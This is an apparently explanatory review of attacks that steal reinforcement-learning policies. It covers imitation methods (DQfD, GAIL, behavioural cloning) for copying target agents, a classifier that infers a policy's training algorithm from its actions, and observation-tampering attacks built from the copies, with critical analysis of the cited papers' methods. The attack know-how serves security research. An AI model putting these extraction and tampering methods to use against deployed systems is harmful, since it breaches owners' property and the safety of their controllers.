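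J_E is the large-margin loss, the only one of the four that directly rewards imitation:

J_E = max [ Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the target's action, and the maximum is over all actions a. The margin l is zero for the target's action and positive for any other action. Behzadan and Hsu set the positive value to 0.8.

Suppose the copy's outputs in a CartPole state are 61 for left and 64 for right. If the target pushed right, the two bracketed values are 61.8 and 64, and the loss is 64 − 64 = 0. If the target pushed left, they are 61 and 64.8, and the loss is 64.8 − 61 = 3.8. Training then raises the value of left or lowers that of right. If the outputs are 63.5 and 64 and the target pushed right, the copy already chooses correctly, but the loss is still 0.3 because right leads by only 0.5 and the loss is zero only when the target's action leads by at least 0.8.

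Hester and colleagues consider the margin loss critical to pretraining. The recordings show only what the target did, not the value of the actions it avoided. Suppose the target always pushed right in some state, and the untrained network happens to value left at 90. The Bellman equation uses the highest value, so this meaningless 90 would spread to the states that lead there, and no recording would correct it. The margin loss forces the value of left below that of right. But the margin loss alone would not constrain how values in successive states relate, and the copy could not go on to improve by Q-learning.

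The margin loss is less suitable for the A2C and PPO targets in the same experiments if those targets sample their actions. Whether a target pushes right 60% or 90% of the time in some state, the average margin loss is lowest when the copy's value for right is exactly 0.8 higher than its value for left. The copy therefore learns which action the target prefers, but not how strongly.

Training has two phases. In the first, Behzadan and Hsu apply 5,000 updates using only the recordings. They try 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 recorded observations, or two, five and ten full episodes of their 500-step CartPole. In the second phase, the copy acts in the environment, and training draws examples from a memory that holds both the recordings and the copy's own experience. New experience eventually overwrites older experience but never the recordings. The margin loss applies only to the recordings, so the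 copy learns from its own experience using reward alone.

This makes the copy's return hard to interpret, because a DQfD copy can become good at CartPole as an ordinary DQN does, by trying actions and collecting rewards. Hester and colleagues found that DQfD learned to outperform the best human demonstration in 14 of 42 Atari games, which pure imitation does not train a copy to do. The second phase helps an attacker who wants a high return, but it may reduce fidelity, because the rewards train the copy to correct the target's mistakes.

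As a control, Hester and colleagues trained the same learner without recordings. DQfD scored better over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 Atari games, and the learner without recordings needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The recordings saved training time on Atari, but Behzadan and Hsu report no such control for CartPole. They plot the first 100,000 steps of training for each target with 5,000 observations and say that this is too short to converge on an optimal policy. They give no table of the copies' returns, so a return ratio is not available. They wanted to use the copies to attack the targets, and a partly trained copy was enough for that.

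### GAIL: training until the two are hard to tell apart

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, requires the copy to act in the environment but gives it no task reward. A second network, the discriminator, supplies a substitute. In Ho and Ermon's convention, the discriminator's output D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the copy and not from the target. Each iteration has three steps:

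1. Run the copy in the environment and record its states and actions.
2. Update the discriminator to raise D on the copy's pairs and lower it on the target's.
3. Update the copy by reinforcement learning, with −log D as the reward for each pair.

A pair with D = 0.9 looks typical of the copy and receives a reward of 0.11, while one with D = 0.1 looks typical of the target and receives 2.30. The copy therefore learns to choose the actions that the target would choose and to reach the states where the target is usually found. As the copy improves, the discriminator becomes less able to tell their pairs apart, and at a perfect match its best output is 0.5 for every pair.

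Formally, the copy π minimises and the discriminator maximises:

E_copy[ log D(s, a) ] + E_target[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH(π)

H measures how random the copy's actions are, and λ controls how strongly the method encourages this randomness. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task but one.

The best discriminator depends on how often each policy produces a given pair. If a pair makes up 3% of the copy's experience and 1% of the target's, the best D is 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. With this discriminator, the first two terms equal the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two policies' experience, up to a constant. Chen and colleagues also use this divergence, to measure fidelity, but they compare the two policies' actions in the same states, whereas GAIL compares the state-action pairs that each policy produces when it runs on its own.

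This difference links imitation to return, which their Theorem 3.1 does not do. The expected discounted return is the sum, over all pairs, of each pair's reward multiplied by its discounted frequency. If the two frequencies are equal for every pair, the returns are therefore equal under any reward function. In practice, the attacker has only a sample of the target's experience, and the frequencies never match exactly.

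Chen and colleagues describe GAIL correctly in their text but give the wrong equations for it. The text defines D as the probability that a sequence came from the target. But their discriminator loss trains D towards 1 on the copy's data and towards 0 on the target's, while the copy's loss rewards a high D. Training with these equations as written would make the copy as easy as possible to distinguish from the target. The copies they report resemble their targets, so the mistake is probably in the paper rather than in the program.

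Because D lies between 0 and 1, the reward −log D is always positive, so a longer CartPole episode gives more total reward almost regardless of what the copy does in it. Even a useless discriminator with D = 0.5 everywhere would give a reward of 0.69 per step and so train the copy to keep the pole up, which is the task itself. A perfect CartPole score is therefore weak evidence that GAIL has imitated anything, and CartPole is the only task on which Chen and colleagues evaluate it.

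Ho and Ermon's other results show that the discriminator does contribute. Good policies finish quickly in Mountain Car and in Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum has to swing up to a given height, so a reward for long episodes works against the copy. From a single trajectory, GAIL still scored −77 in Acrobot against the target's −75, and −102 in Mountain Car against −99. A random policy scored −200 in both.

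### How cloning and GAIL compare

The table below shows some of Ho and Ermon's results, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the target scores 1. In HalfCheetah and Humanoid, simulated bodies learn to run or walk, and in Reacher a two-jointed arm has to touch a point.

| Task | Recorded trajectories | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| CartPole | 10 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
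| HalfCheetah | 4 | −0.04 | 1.01 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 0.13 | 1.07 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 0.59 | 1.08 |
| Reacher | 4 | 0.82 | −0.61 |
| Reacher | 18 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

GAIL does much better than cloning on most tasks when recordings are scarce, and the gap narrows as more are added. The exception is Reacher, where GAIL with four trajectories did worse than random actions and its results varied widely between runs. Encouraging randomness with a small λ improved GAIL's score, but cloning still did better.

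A decade of further work has aimed largely at making GAIL more stable and more widely applicable, according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025). *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares DAIL, a newer adversarial method, with cloning on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Average returns, apparently on a normalised scale, were between 0.04 and 0.23 for cloning and between 0.88 and 1.72 for DAIL. IQ-Learn, a leading method without a discriminator, scored lower than cloning on all four tasks, although the difference on Walker2d was within the margin of error.

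Cloning's poor scores are consistent with Foster and colleagues' more encouraging results in Walker2d. Foster and colleagues studied the effect of episode length, whereas the comparisons with adversarial methods measure how much return a copy earns from a given set of recordings. For an attacker, the main lesson is that GAIL can make up for a shortage of recordings by training the copy in the environment.

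GAIL needs a great deal of practice in the environment. For CartPole, Ho and Ermon ran 300 iterations with 5,000 state-action pairs each, a total of 1.5 million steps or 7,500 full episodes, to imitate as few as 50 recorded pairs. HalfCheetah took 25 million steps and Humanoid 75 million. GAIL needs no further access to the target, but an attacker with recordings and no simulator could not run it. Zhuang and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that GAIL uses collected data and "does not need further access to the environment".

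### Repeating until the return matches

Chen and colleagues put GAIL inside a loop. Once their classifier has guessed the target's algorithm family, the loop works as follows:

1. Train a copy with GAIL in the environment, using the guessed family's algorithm to update it.
2. Measure the return of the copy and of the target.
3. If the copy's return is lower, train another copy. Otherwise, output this one.

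In theory, each GAIL run continues until the Jensen-Shannon divergence falls below a chosen threshold. In the experiments, Chen and colleagues instead stop each run after 100 iterations. The return alone determines whether the loop ends, so a copy with a high return would end it even if its actions matched the target's poorly. They measure that match only in the evaluation.

They illustrate the loop with a PPO target and a PPO copy. The first attempt fell short of the target's return, and they think this was because the copy had learned the target's random, low-reward behaviour. The second attempt matched the target's return. They say that an attacker who guesses the algorithm correctly will very probably succeed in "a couple of rounds".

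The loop has no limit on the number of attempts. The attacker needs two attempts on average if each has a 50% chance of success, and 20 if each has a 5% chance. If the copy can never match the target, the loop never ends. The stopping condition is also strict. When a CartPole target always scores the maximum of 200, the copy must average exactly 200 in the evaluation. Repeated attempts also favour copies that did well by chance in the evaluation, which makes the final return weaker evidence of the copy's performance.

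### What the theft saves

Chen and colleagues estimate that the imitation stage takes about as many resources as training a new policy from scratch, so a second attempt would double the total. Ho and Ermon's results are consistent with this estimate, since GAIL needed about as many environment steps as reinforcement learning had needed to train the policies it imitated.

The classifier adds much more work because it needs 50 shadow models, which are policies trained without imitating the target, from each of five families. Before copying begins, the attacker therefore has 250 policies that exceed a return threshold for the task. The classifier needs to be trained only once for a given task, and the attacker can reuse it on other targets. But for someone who only wants a policy that plays CartPole or Pong well, this attack takes far more work than training one directly.

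Copying could still be worthwhile when the owner has put much effort into designing a reward function that produces safe and smooth behaviour, because GAIL can imitate that behaviour without knowing the function. Chen and colleagues' loop lacks this advantage because it needs rewards to decide when to stop. An attacker without rewards could instead use the test with held-out episodes, provided that the target is deterministic and its actions are discrete.

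Recordings can also reduce the need for exploration, as DQfD's head start in Atari shows. An attacker who wants to predict or mislead this particular target needs fidelity, which reinforcement learning from scratch would achieve only by luck.

An attacker who uses GAIL still needs a good simulator, so stealing the policy saves little on simulation. It might save some real-world testing, but only if the copy behaves like the tested policy in the situations that matter, and a similar average return doesn't show that it does.

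Two shortcuts could reduce the training that imitation needs. Ho and Ermon suggest starting GAIL from a cloned policy, since cloning takes no steps in the environment. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from one of the shadow models. This weakens their stopping test, because a shadow model may come close to the target's return before it has copied anything.

An attacker with plenty of recordings can start with the least effort by using behavioral cloning and checking the clone on episodes held out from training. GAIL needs millions of practice steps, so it is worth using only if the clone fails.

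## Guessing the training algorithm from a policy's actions

Chen and colleagues guess which algorithm produced the target policy before they train a copy. They believe the copy must be trained with the same algorithm, but their theorem does not imply this. The guess matters even if no one copies the policy, because an owner may want to keep the training method confidential. If 200 pushes of a cart are enough to reveal it, anyone who can observe the policy's actions can learn it.

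The approach had precedents. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) trained thousands of networks to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a classifier to predict from a network's outputs how it had been built and trained. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019) did something similar with robot policies. Its attacker trains shadow policies for several candidate configurations of a robot, then uses a classifier to infer which configuration the target policy was trained on.

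### From shadow models to a label

Chen and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Train 50 shadow models that pass the task's reward threshold with each of five algorithms: A2C, PPO, ACER, ACKTR and DQN.
2. Run each of these 250 policies 50 times and record 200 actions per run. This gives 12,500 sequences for each environment, each labelled with its algorithm.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the sequence.
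4. Run the target from several starting states, classify each sequence of actions, and take the most frequent label.

The classifier's input contains only actions. In CartPole, it is a sequence of 200 left or right moves, which covers a whole episode. In Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, an episode can last up to 10,000 actions, so 200 actions cover only a small part of it. The classifier is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal memory after each. A final layer turns the memory into five probabilities that add up to 1.

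The reward threshold excludes poor policies from the training data. This prevents the classifier from telling algorithms apart by how badly their policies play, but it may also make the classifier unreliable on a mediocre target.

### How often the label is right

Chen and colleagues used 80% of the sequences for training and 20% for testing, which leaves about 500 test sequences per algorithm. They compared the LSTM with three simpler classifiers on CartPole: a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain feed-forward network), a support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

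| Classifier | PPO | DQN | A2C | ACKTR | ACER | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99% | 95% | 82% | 82% | 54% | 82.4% |
| MLP | 79.4% | 47% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 41.8% | 60% |
| SVM | 79.6% | 21% | 74.8% | 28.6% | 27.6% | 46.3% |
| Random forest | 77.8% | 37.6% | 34.8% | 44.8% | 28.6% | 44.6% |

The simpler classifiers treat each position in the sequence as a separate input, so they recognise a pattern that starts one step later than usual less easily than the LSTM does. The gap is widest for DQN, where the SVM does no better than chance. A DQN policy in CartPole is therefore probably distinguished by the order of its actions rather than the direction it pushes at any particular step.

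Most of the LSTM's mistakes were among three of the actor-critic algorithms. It labelled 28% of ACER sequences as A2C and 19% as ACKTR, and it labelled 16% of A2C sequences as ACER.

In Pong, the LSTM correctly identified 100% of DQN sequences, 99% of ACER, 93% of ACKTR, 86% of PPO and 68% of A2C, an average of 89%. ACER was the hardest algorithm to recognise in CartPole but the second easiest in Pong, so the patterns the classifier uses evidently depend on the task. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher average in Pong to its larger set of actions, six instead of two. That is plausible, but comparing these two tasks can't confirm it because they differ in many other ways.

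If the five algorithms are equally common among targets, the CartPole results imply that an attacker who sees a label of DQN can expect it to be right more than 99% of the time. The figure is 93% for PPO, 81% for ACKTR, 72% for A2C and 65% for ACER.

All these percentages are for single sequences. Chen and colleagues recommend the majority vote but do not report how accurate it is. If the errors on different runs of a target were independent, a vote over 50 runs would identify an ACER target about 98% of the time, up from 54%. But all the runs come from the same policy, so the classifier may make the same mistake on each one. If it classifies every run correctly for 54% of ACER policies and incorrectly for the rest, voting does not improve accuracy. Accuracy figures for each shadow model would show which case is closer to the truth.

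### Which actions give an algorithm away

To find out what the classifier relies on, Chen and colleagues used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that makes small changes to an input and measures how much each change alters the output. They applied it to 200 Pong sequences, about 40 per algorithm, and noted the most influential action in each.

Near the start of the sequence, the influential action was usually an "up" for A2C and a "down" for ACKTR. For DQN, it was a cluster of early idle steps. The influential actions for PPO were "downs" throughout the sequence, though their influence varied widely, and those for ACER were "ups" and idle steps throughout. Chen and colleagues conclude that the algorithms have "quite different characteristics in making action decisions".

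The analysis describes the classifier better than it describes the algorithms. Nothing in the mathematics of A2C favours moving up, or in that of ACKTR moving down, and the paper gives no reason for either preference. The 200 sequences came from the classifier's own training data, so some of these preferences may be specific to particular shadow models. The single most influential action is also a poor explanation for a classifier whose advantage lies in recognising patterns over time. On the plot, the top action's influence appears to be only about 0.005 for DQN and ACER, the two algorithms that the classifier recognises best in Pong, so their labels must depend on many actions together. LIME as used here does not show how those actions combine.

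### The same policies in training and testing

A more serious problem with the accuracy figures is that Chen and colleagues split the *sequences* at random into training and test sets, without keeping each policy's sequences together. Each shadow model produced 50 sequences, so on average 40 went into the training set and 10 into the test set. Practically every test sequence therefore came from a policy whose other sequences were in the training set. A classifier could do well by learning to recognize the 250 individual policies, without learning anything general about the five algorithms. It would then fail on a real target, whose policy would not be among those 250.

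Oh and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, had already warned that predicting a model's attributes can become "arbitrarily easy" if the target or similar models are in the training set. They trained their classifier on 5,000 networks and tested it on 1,000 others. Chen and colleagues could have done the same on a smaller scale by reserving ten of the 50 shadow models per algorithm for testing.

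A second experiment partly makes up for this. Chen and colleagues trained new CartPole targets with altered settings and classified them with the original LSTM:

| Target's settings | PPO | DQN | A2C | ACKTR | ACER | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 99% | 95% | 82% | 82% | 54% | 82.4% |
| Learning rate +50% | 98% | 80% | 73% | 86% | 58% | 79% |
| Learning rate −20% | 91% | 72% | 86% | 91% | 52% | 78.4% |
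| Twice the training steps | 83% | 88% | 71% | 87% | 71% | 80% |
| One more hidden layer | 65% | 96% | 72% | 66% | 59% | 71.6% |

None of these targets was among the 250 shadow models. If the classifier had only memorised individual policies, its accuracy would have fallen to around 20%. The average stayed between 71.6% and 80%, so the classifier learned something that carries over to new policies. With a changed learning rate or longer training, the average fell by only 2 to 4 points, which suggests the overlap between training and test data added little to the CartPole average.

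The strength of that conclusion depends on the number of new targets, which Chen and colleagues do not report. Eight of the 20 results with altered settings are higher than the result with default settings, and accuracy on ACER rose from 54% to 71% when training was twice as long. Differences this large would be unsurprising if each figure came from only a few policies. Chen and colleagues ran no such test in Pong, so the overlap could account for much more of the 89% average there.

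### Algorithm or default settings

Chen and colleagues trained every shadow model with the default settings of the OpenAI Baselines code library. Each algorithm therefore always had the same learning rate, batch size and other settings, so the classifier may have learned to recognise these settings rather than the algorithm.

A2C and PPO show how hard the two are to separate. Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022), in *A2C is a special case of PPO*, prove that PPO performs the same update as A2C under certain settings. PPO's objective uses the ratio

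r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

which compares the probability of an action under the network being updated with its probability under the network that collected the data. PPO multiplies r by the action's advantage and stops rewarding changes that move r too far from 1. But PPO usually makes several passes over each batch of data, and until the first update the two networks are identical. So r is 1 and the limit has no effect. At that point the gradient of r equals the gradient of log π(a | s), which is the one A2C uses. If PPO makes only one pass and uses the whole batch at once, the limit never comes into play.

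Huang and colleagues confirmed this in CartPole. They gave PPO the optimiser and learning rate of A2C, had it update every 5 steps with a single pass over the data, and turned off its other refinements. After 3,000 steps of training from the same random seed, PPO and A2C had produced the same model. They conclude that papers comparing PPO with A2C are really comparing two sets of hyperparameters, the settings a programmer chooses before training.

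Yet A2C and PPO are among the algorithms that Chen and colleagues' classifier separates best. In CartPole, it labelled 1.6% of A2C sequences as PPO and no PPO sequences as A2C. The classifier must therefore be detecting some effect of the settings that distinguish the two. For a target trained by PPO with Huang and colleagues' settings, both "A2C" and "PPO" would be correct labels.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an algorithm by its learning rule and hyperparameters together, and calls this standard practice in benchmarking. By that definition the classifier does identify algorithms, but only in the version it was trained on, and an owner who has spent months tuning a controller has probably changed the default hyperparameters.

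The experiment with altered settings only begins to address this. Chen and colleagues changed one setting at a time, and they kept changes to the learning rate small because they feared that larger ones would make training unstable. They conclude that the training algorithm matters more for classification than the network's configuration. The PPO results fit poorly with that conclusion, since adding one hidden layer reduced accuracy from 99% to 65% with no change of algorithm.

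Oh and colleagues avoided much of the problem by randomly varying the architecture, optimiser, batch size and training data across their networks. Their classifier therefore had to rely on signs of an optimiser that held across many combinations. An attacker could likewise train shadow models with a wide range of settings, but would need to train more of them.

### Why DQN stands out

Chen and colleagues attribute the high accuracy on DQN to its being value-based, while the other four algorithms are actor-critic methods. Another possible explanation is network depth, since only the DQN network has a single hidden layer by default. The altered-settings test rules this out for CartPole, where the classifier still recognised 96% of DQN sequences when the DQN network had a second hidden layer.

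The other explanation is that only the DQN policies are deterministic. A deterministic policy may balance the pole with a regular rhythm of pushes that random sampling would interrupt. The LSTM could pick up this difference without detecting anything about how the policies learned. The classifier confused DQN only with PPO, including in 14% of PPO sequences in Pong, which would make sense if those PPO policies had become nearly deterministic by the end of training. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by running their PPO policies with the most probable action at every step. If the classifier had then labelled them DQN, an owner could mislead an attacker by turning off the sampling.

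### Evidence from other experiments

Other researchers have also found that policies trained by different algorithms behave differently. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo*, had already tried to identify algorithms from single frames of a game instead of actions. They trained a separate image classifier for each of 13 Atari games to tell seven algorithms apart. The average F1 score ranged from 0.73 in Atlantis to 0.96 in five other games. F1 combines the share of an algorithm's frames that the classifier finds with the share of its labels that are right, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

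These scores may also be too high. Such and colleagues tested on 20% of the frames and do not say that these came from different policies than the training frames. They also did not match the policies by skill for this test, so a frame from late in a game could be enough to rule out the weaker algorithms.

In Seaquest, the classifier often confused A2C with two evolutionary methods, which improve policies by random variation and selection, because all three had produced policies that played in the same mediocre way. No classifier can tell algorithms apart if they lead to the same behaviour. Policies can differ more in CartPole, since many ways of pushing the cart keep the pole up for 200 steps. In a task with only one good way to act, well-trained policies would act nearly identically, so their actions would reveal little about how they were trained.

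The same reasoning may explain a result from Oh and colleagues. They identified a digit classifier's optimiser 71.8% of the time from its full list of probabilities on 100 images, but only 36.1% of the time from the top label alone, compared with 33.3% by chance. The networks were all at least 98% accurate, so they gave almost the same labels. Chen and colleagues' attacker also sees only the chosen action, but good policies, unlike good digit classifiers, can differ in what they choose.

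Two papers describe differences between algorithms that a person could notice. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) reports that in *PAC-Man* environments, PPO policies chase the capsules that make ghosts vulnerable so "recklessly" that they often run into ghosts that are still dangerous. DQN policies are more sensitive to whether a ghost is vulnerable. *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023) compares DQN, its variant D3QN, A2C and PPO on a model used to study climate policy, and finds that they learn clearly different policies. But A2C struggled to learn the task at all in the episodes allowed, so part of the difference is in skill. Chen and colleagues' reward threshold is meant to remove such differences.

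The best evidence that the learning method itself leaves a trace comes from *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026). They trained DQN and PPO to find the goal in a maze, with networks that were identical up to the output layers, and compared the networks' internal activity between pairs of states. DQN's activity was similar for states that play equivalent roles in the maze, such as mirror images, while PPO's was similar for states that call for the same action. They found a weaker form of this pattern in CartPole and Pong.

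DQN and PPO also collect their data differently, so Halvagal and colleagues added a third method, Deep SARSA, which learns values as DQN does but collects data as PPO does. Its internal activity resembled DQN's, which suggests that the learning objective causes the difference in activity between DQN and PPO. Chen and colleagues' experiments had no such control.

An attacker can't see inside the network, however, and in the maze both policies reached the goal. Differences in internal activity may not affect the actions in ordinary play, but they could in unusual states. For example, when Halvagal and colleagues rotated the images in Atari games, DQN's performance held up better than PPO's. An attacker who can alter the target's inputs might therefore learn more about its training than one who only watches.

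### Algorithms outside the five

The classifier's probabilities for its five labels always add up to 1, so it assigns one of these labels, possibly with high confidence, even to a target trained by another method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier fails on these targets, such as combinations of several models and multi-agent systems. For this reason, they also suggest secret training algorithms as a defence.

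An attacker who suspects another algorithm can add it to the pool by training another 50 shadow models and retraining the classifier. To handle an algorithm the attacker doesn't know about, the classifier would need a sixth answer, "none of these", perhaps given whenever none of the five labels receives a high probability. Chen and colleagues did not test this option. A simple test would be to leave one of the five algorithms out of training and measure how confidently the classifier mislabels policies trained with it.

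## Whether the copy must be trained with the target's algorithm

Chen and colleagues identify the target's algorithm family because they expect a copy trained with any other algorithm to fail. Their experiments support this, but only for a few policies in CartPole. Other researchers have copied policies without using the target's algorithm, and some of those copies were not neural networks.

### Matched and mismatched copies in CartPole

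Chen and colleagues copied a PPO target and a DQN target, each with two versions of GAIL. One version trained the copy on the discriminator's rewards with PPO, and the other with DQN. In two of the four resulting pairings, the target and the copy used the same algorithm. They repeated the process 30 times and plotted the copies' returns as cumulative distributions, which show the share of copies that earned a given number of points or fewer. If most copies are good, the curve stays near zero until just below 200 points and then rises steeply.

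For both targets, Chen and colleagues report that matched copies had "a big chance" of earning a return as high as the target's, while mismatched copies "can rarely reach high rewards". The text gives no averages or success rates. With 30 copies in a group, the margin of error on a success rate is at most about 18 percentage points, so a difference as large as the one described is probably real for these targets. But there appears to have been only one target of each kind. If so, the repetitions only show how much results vary between copying runs, and other DQN and PPO policies might give different results.

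In a second comparison, Chen and colleagues tracked the copy's return over repeated cycles of GAIL. When the target and the copy both used PPO, the second cycle produced a good copy and the sixth produced another. They then trained PPO copies of an ACER target, as an attacker who picked an algorithm at random might do, and no copy reached the target's return.

The ACER result is weak evidence that the algorithms must match. At a success rate of two in six cycles, six failures in a row would happen 9% of the time even if the mismatch made no difference. The text doesn't give the number of cycles in the ACER experiment, and it describes only one such target.

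It is also unclear what counts as a mismatch. Chen and colleagues distinguish DQN from the actor-critic methods to explain their classifier's accuracy on DQN. If that distinction defines a mismatch, ACER and PPO match, and the copy should have worked. If each algorithm is its own family, A2C and PPO are mismatched, although Huang and colleagues proved that PPO with certain settings is A2C.

Chen and colleagues may have trained some copies with a different algorithm from the target's. In a separate experiment on watermarks, they extracted A2C, PPO and DQN policies, and the copies earned the same return as their targets in ordinary CartPole. However, they name only PPO and DQN as algorithms for training copies with GAIL. If they used PPO to copy the A2C policies, those copies matched their targets' return despite the difference in algorithm.

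All of this evidence concerns return. Chen and colleagues also write that an attacker with the wrong algorithm "can hardly recover the model with high fidelity", but they measured fidelity only for copies trained with the target's algorithm.

### Other explanations for the gap

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the "distinct features" of the algorithms and to their theorem's condition on hypothesis classes, which they misread as a condition on training algorithms. They don't explain how the target's training history would make its behaviour harder for another algorithm to imitate. Several ordinary features of the experiment could have produced the gap.

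One possibility is that DQN works poorly inside GAIL. The original GAIL updates the copy with TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a forerunner of PPO that limits the size of each update. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) credits TRPO with making the policy more stable when the training signal is noisy. DQN has no such limit. It also learns from stored experience, and because GAIL's rewards change whenever the discriminator does, stored rewards go out of date unless the program recalculates them. The two versions also had different starting points, as Chen and colleagues based the PPO version on the OpenAI Baselines library and the DQN version on a 2019 Harvard thesis about modelling human play in *Space Invaders*.

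A weak DQN version would explain why DQN copies of the PPO target failed, but not why DQN copies of the DQN target did well or why PPO copies of that target did badly. Each version did better on its own kind of target, and any rival explanation has to account for this. The pattern is the best evidence Chen and colleagues have.

The way the policies choose their actions could make a copy easier to tell from its target when the two use different algorithms. In a state where a DQN target always pushes right, a PPO copy might still push left one time in 20, and each of those pushes helps the discriminator identify the copy. The copy could become almost deterministic with more training, but Chen and colleagues allowed only a third as many iterations as Ho and Ermon did on CartPole. A DQN copy of a PPO target repeats one action in states where the target varies, and more training can't remove that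 difference.

The failures are still surprising, because GAIL's usual reward favours long CartPole episodes, so a mismatched copy might score 200 even if it imitated badly. The low scores suggest that the training itself went wrong, perhaps because it was too short, the settings were unsuitable or the program used a different reward.

Training settings alone can make a large difference to the quality of a copy. In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) extracted image classifiers and compared two standard rules for adjusting a network's weights, Adam and SGD (stochastic gradient descent). Adam always produced a significantly worse copy. An experimenter who used Adam on one kind of target and SGD on another could easily have attributed the difference to the targets. Chen and colleagues do not describe searching for good settings in any of their four pairings.

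The lack of a behavioural cloning test matters here too, because cloning uses no reinforcement learning algorithm. If clones of both targets had scored 200, the failures would have been due to GAIL.

### Copying without the target's algorithm

In 2019, Behzadan and Hsu used DQfD, a value-based method, to copy three target policies, two of which were actor-critic policies. They did not report returns for the partly trained copies, so the only figures relevant to whether the algorithms must match come from the attacks they built with those copies.

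In one attack, a second policy decides when to tamper with what the target observes, and it uses the copy's action values to work out which action would be worst. With 5,000 recorded observations per target, this cost each target about 490 of the 500 available points:

| Target | Average points lost | Average number of steps tampered with |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 490.7 | 7.1 |
| A2C | 490.9 | 8.5 |
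| PPO | 490.2 | 8.7 |

The attack worked about as well on the actor-critic targets as on the DQN target. But it is a weak test of a copy, because Behzadan and Hsu assumed that all tampering succeeds. The attacker in effect controlled the cart for seven or eight steps, and a few bad pushes will topple the pole under any policy. They did not compare the results with an attack that used action values from an unrelated policy.

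Their other attack depends more on similarity between the copy and the target. It changes a state slightly so that the copy picks a different action, then checks whether the target's action changes too. With 1,000 observations, this worked on 3 steps per episode for the DQN target and 75 for the PPO target. We would expect the opposite if it helped to train the copy with an algorithm from the target's family. But if the PPO target sampled its actions, some of those 75 changes would have happened without any tampering.

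Zhuang and colleagues provide clearer evidence because they report returns. They used behavioural cloning to copy targets trained with SAC and with TQC (truncated quantile critics), two algorithms for continuous actions, and told the attacker nothing about either. Some of the clones earned almost the full return. However, both algorithms are actor-critic methods, and every target's output was deterministic. The SAC targets controlled walking robots and the TQC targets controlled robot arms, so the results can't show whether one algorithm's policies are easier to copy. Zhuang and colleagues say that performance may vary with the target's algorithm and that this needs further study.

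### Students of DQN teachers

Research on compressing policies offers much better data on DQN targets. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained a DQN teacher for each of several Atari games. They recorded the screens each teacher received and the values it assigned to every action, then trained a separate student network on these recordings by supervised learning. The student did not play the games or receive rewards during training.

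One experiment compared three ways of training the student on four games, using the same architecture for student and teacher. The scores below are percentages of the teacher's score.

| Game | Teacher's best action only | All action values, squared error | All action values, converted to probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 77.6% | 33.9% | 94.7% |
| Freeway | 101.4% | 99.4% | 103.5% |
| Pong | 94.9% | 94.4% | 100.9% |
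| Q*bert | 147.6% | 122.2% | 155.0% |

The "best action only" students are the most relevant to extraction, because an outside observer can see a DQN's chosen action but not its Q-values. They learned by ordinary behavioural cloning with the log loss, without any Q-learning, and reached at least 94.9% of the teacher's score on three of the four games.

In this experiment, keeping the value-based form of the target made the copy worse. The squared-error students learned to reproduce the teacher's action values, so they came closest to being DQNs themselves, but they did worst on all four games. Rusu and colleagues explain that in many states the actions have nearly equal values, so the teacher's choice depends on tiny differences, and the squared error gives these very little weight.

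Rusu and colleagues trained their most successful students on probabilities, which they calculated by dividing the teacher's action values by 0.01 and applying the softmax function. If two actions have values of 1.00 and 1.01, the better one gets a probability of 0.73. If the values are 1.00 and 1.05, it gets 0.993. The student therefore learns which action the teacher would choose and how much the choice matters. The gain over students that saw only the best action ranged from 2 percentage points in Freeway to 17 in Breakout.

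The student also did not need to match the teacher's size. In a second experiment on ten games, students trained on these probabilities had about 25%, 7% or 4% of the teacher's parameters. The geometric means of their scores were 108%, 102% and 84% of the teachers'. Results varied widely between games, and the smallest student reached only 21% of its teacher's score in Space Invaders.

Rusu and colleagues note that a small network trained directly as a DQN scores considerably lower. They suspect that Q-learning needs a larger network to find a good policy, even though a smaller one can represent it. If they are right, an attacker with a small network would do better to train it to imitate the target than to train it with the target's algorithm.

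The owner's advantages limit how far these results apply to theft. Each student learned from 500 hours of play, or 27 million decisions, while Behzadan and Hsu used at most 5,000 observations. During the recordings, the teacher made 5% of its moves at random to show the student more varied situations, but the training data still contained the teacher's preferred action for each one. An outsider could not arrange this. The results also measure accuracy, not fidelity. In Q*bert, the student scored about 50% higher than its teacher, so it was clearly not playing the same way.

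### Decision trees that play as well as networks

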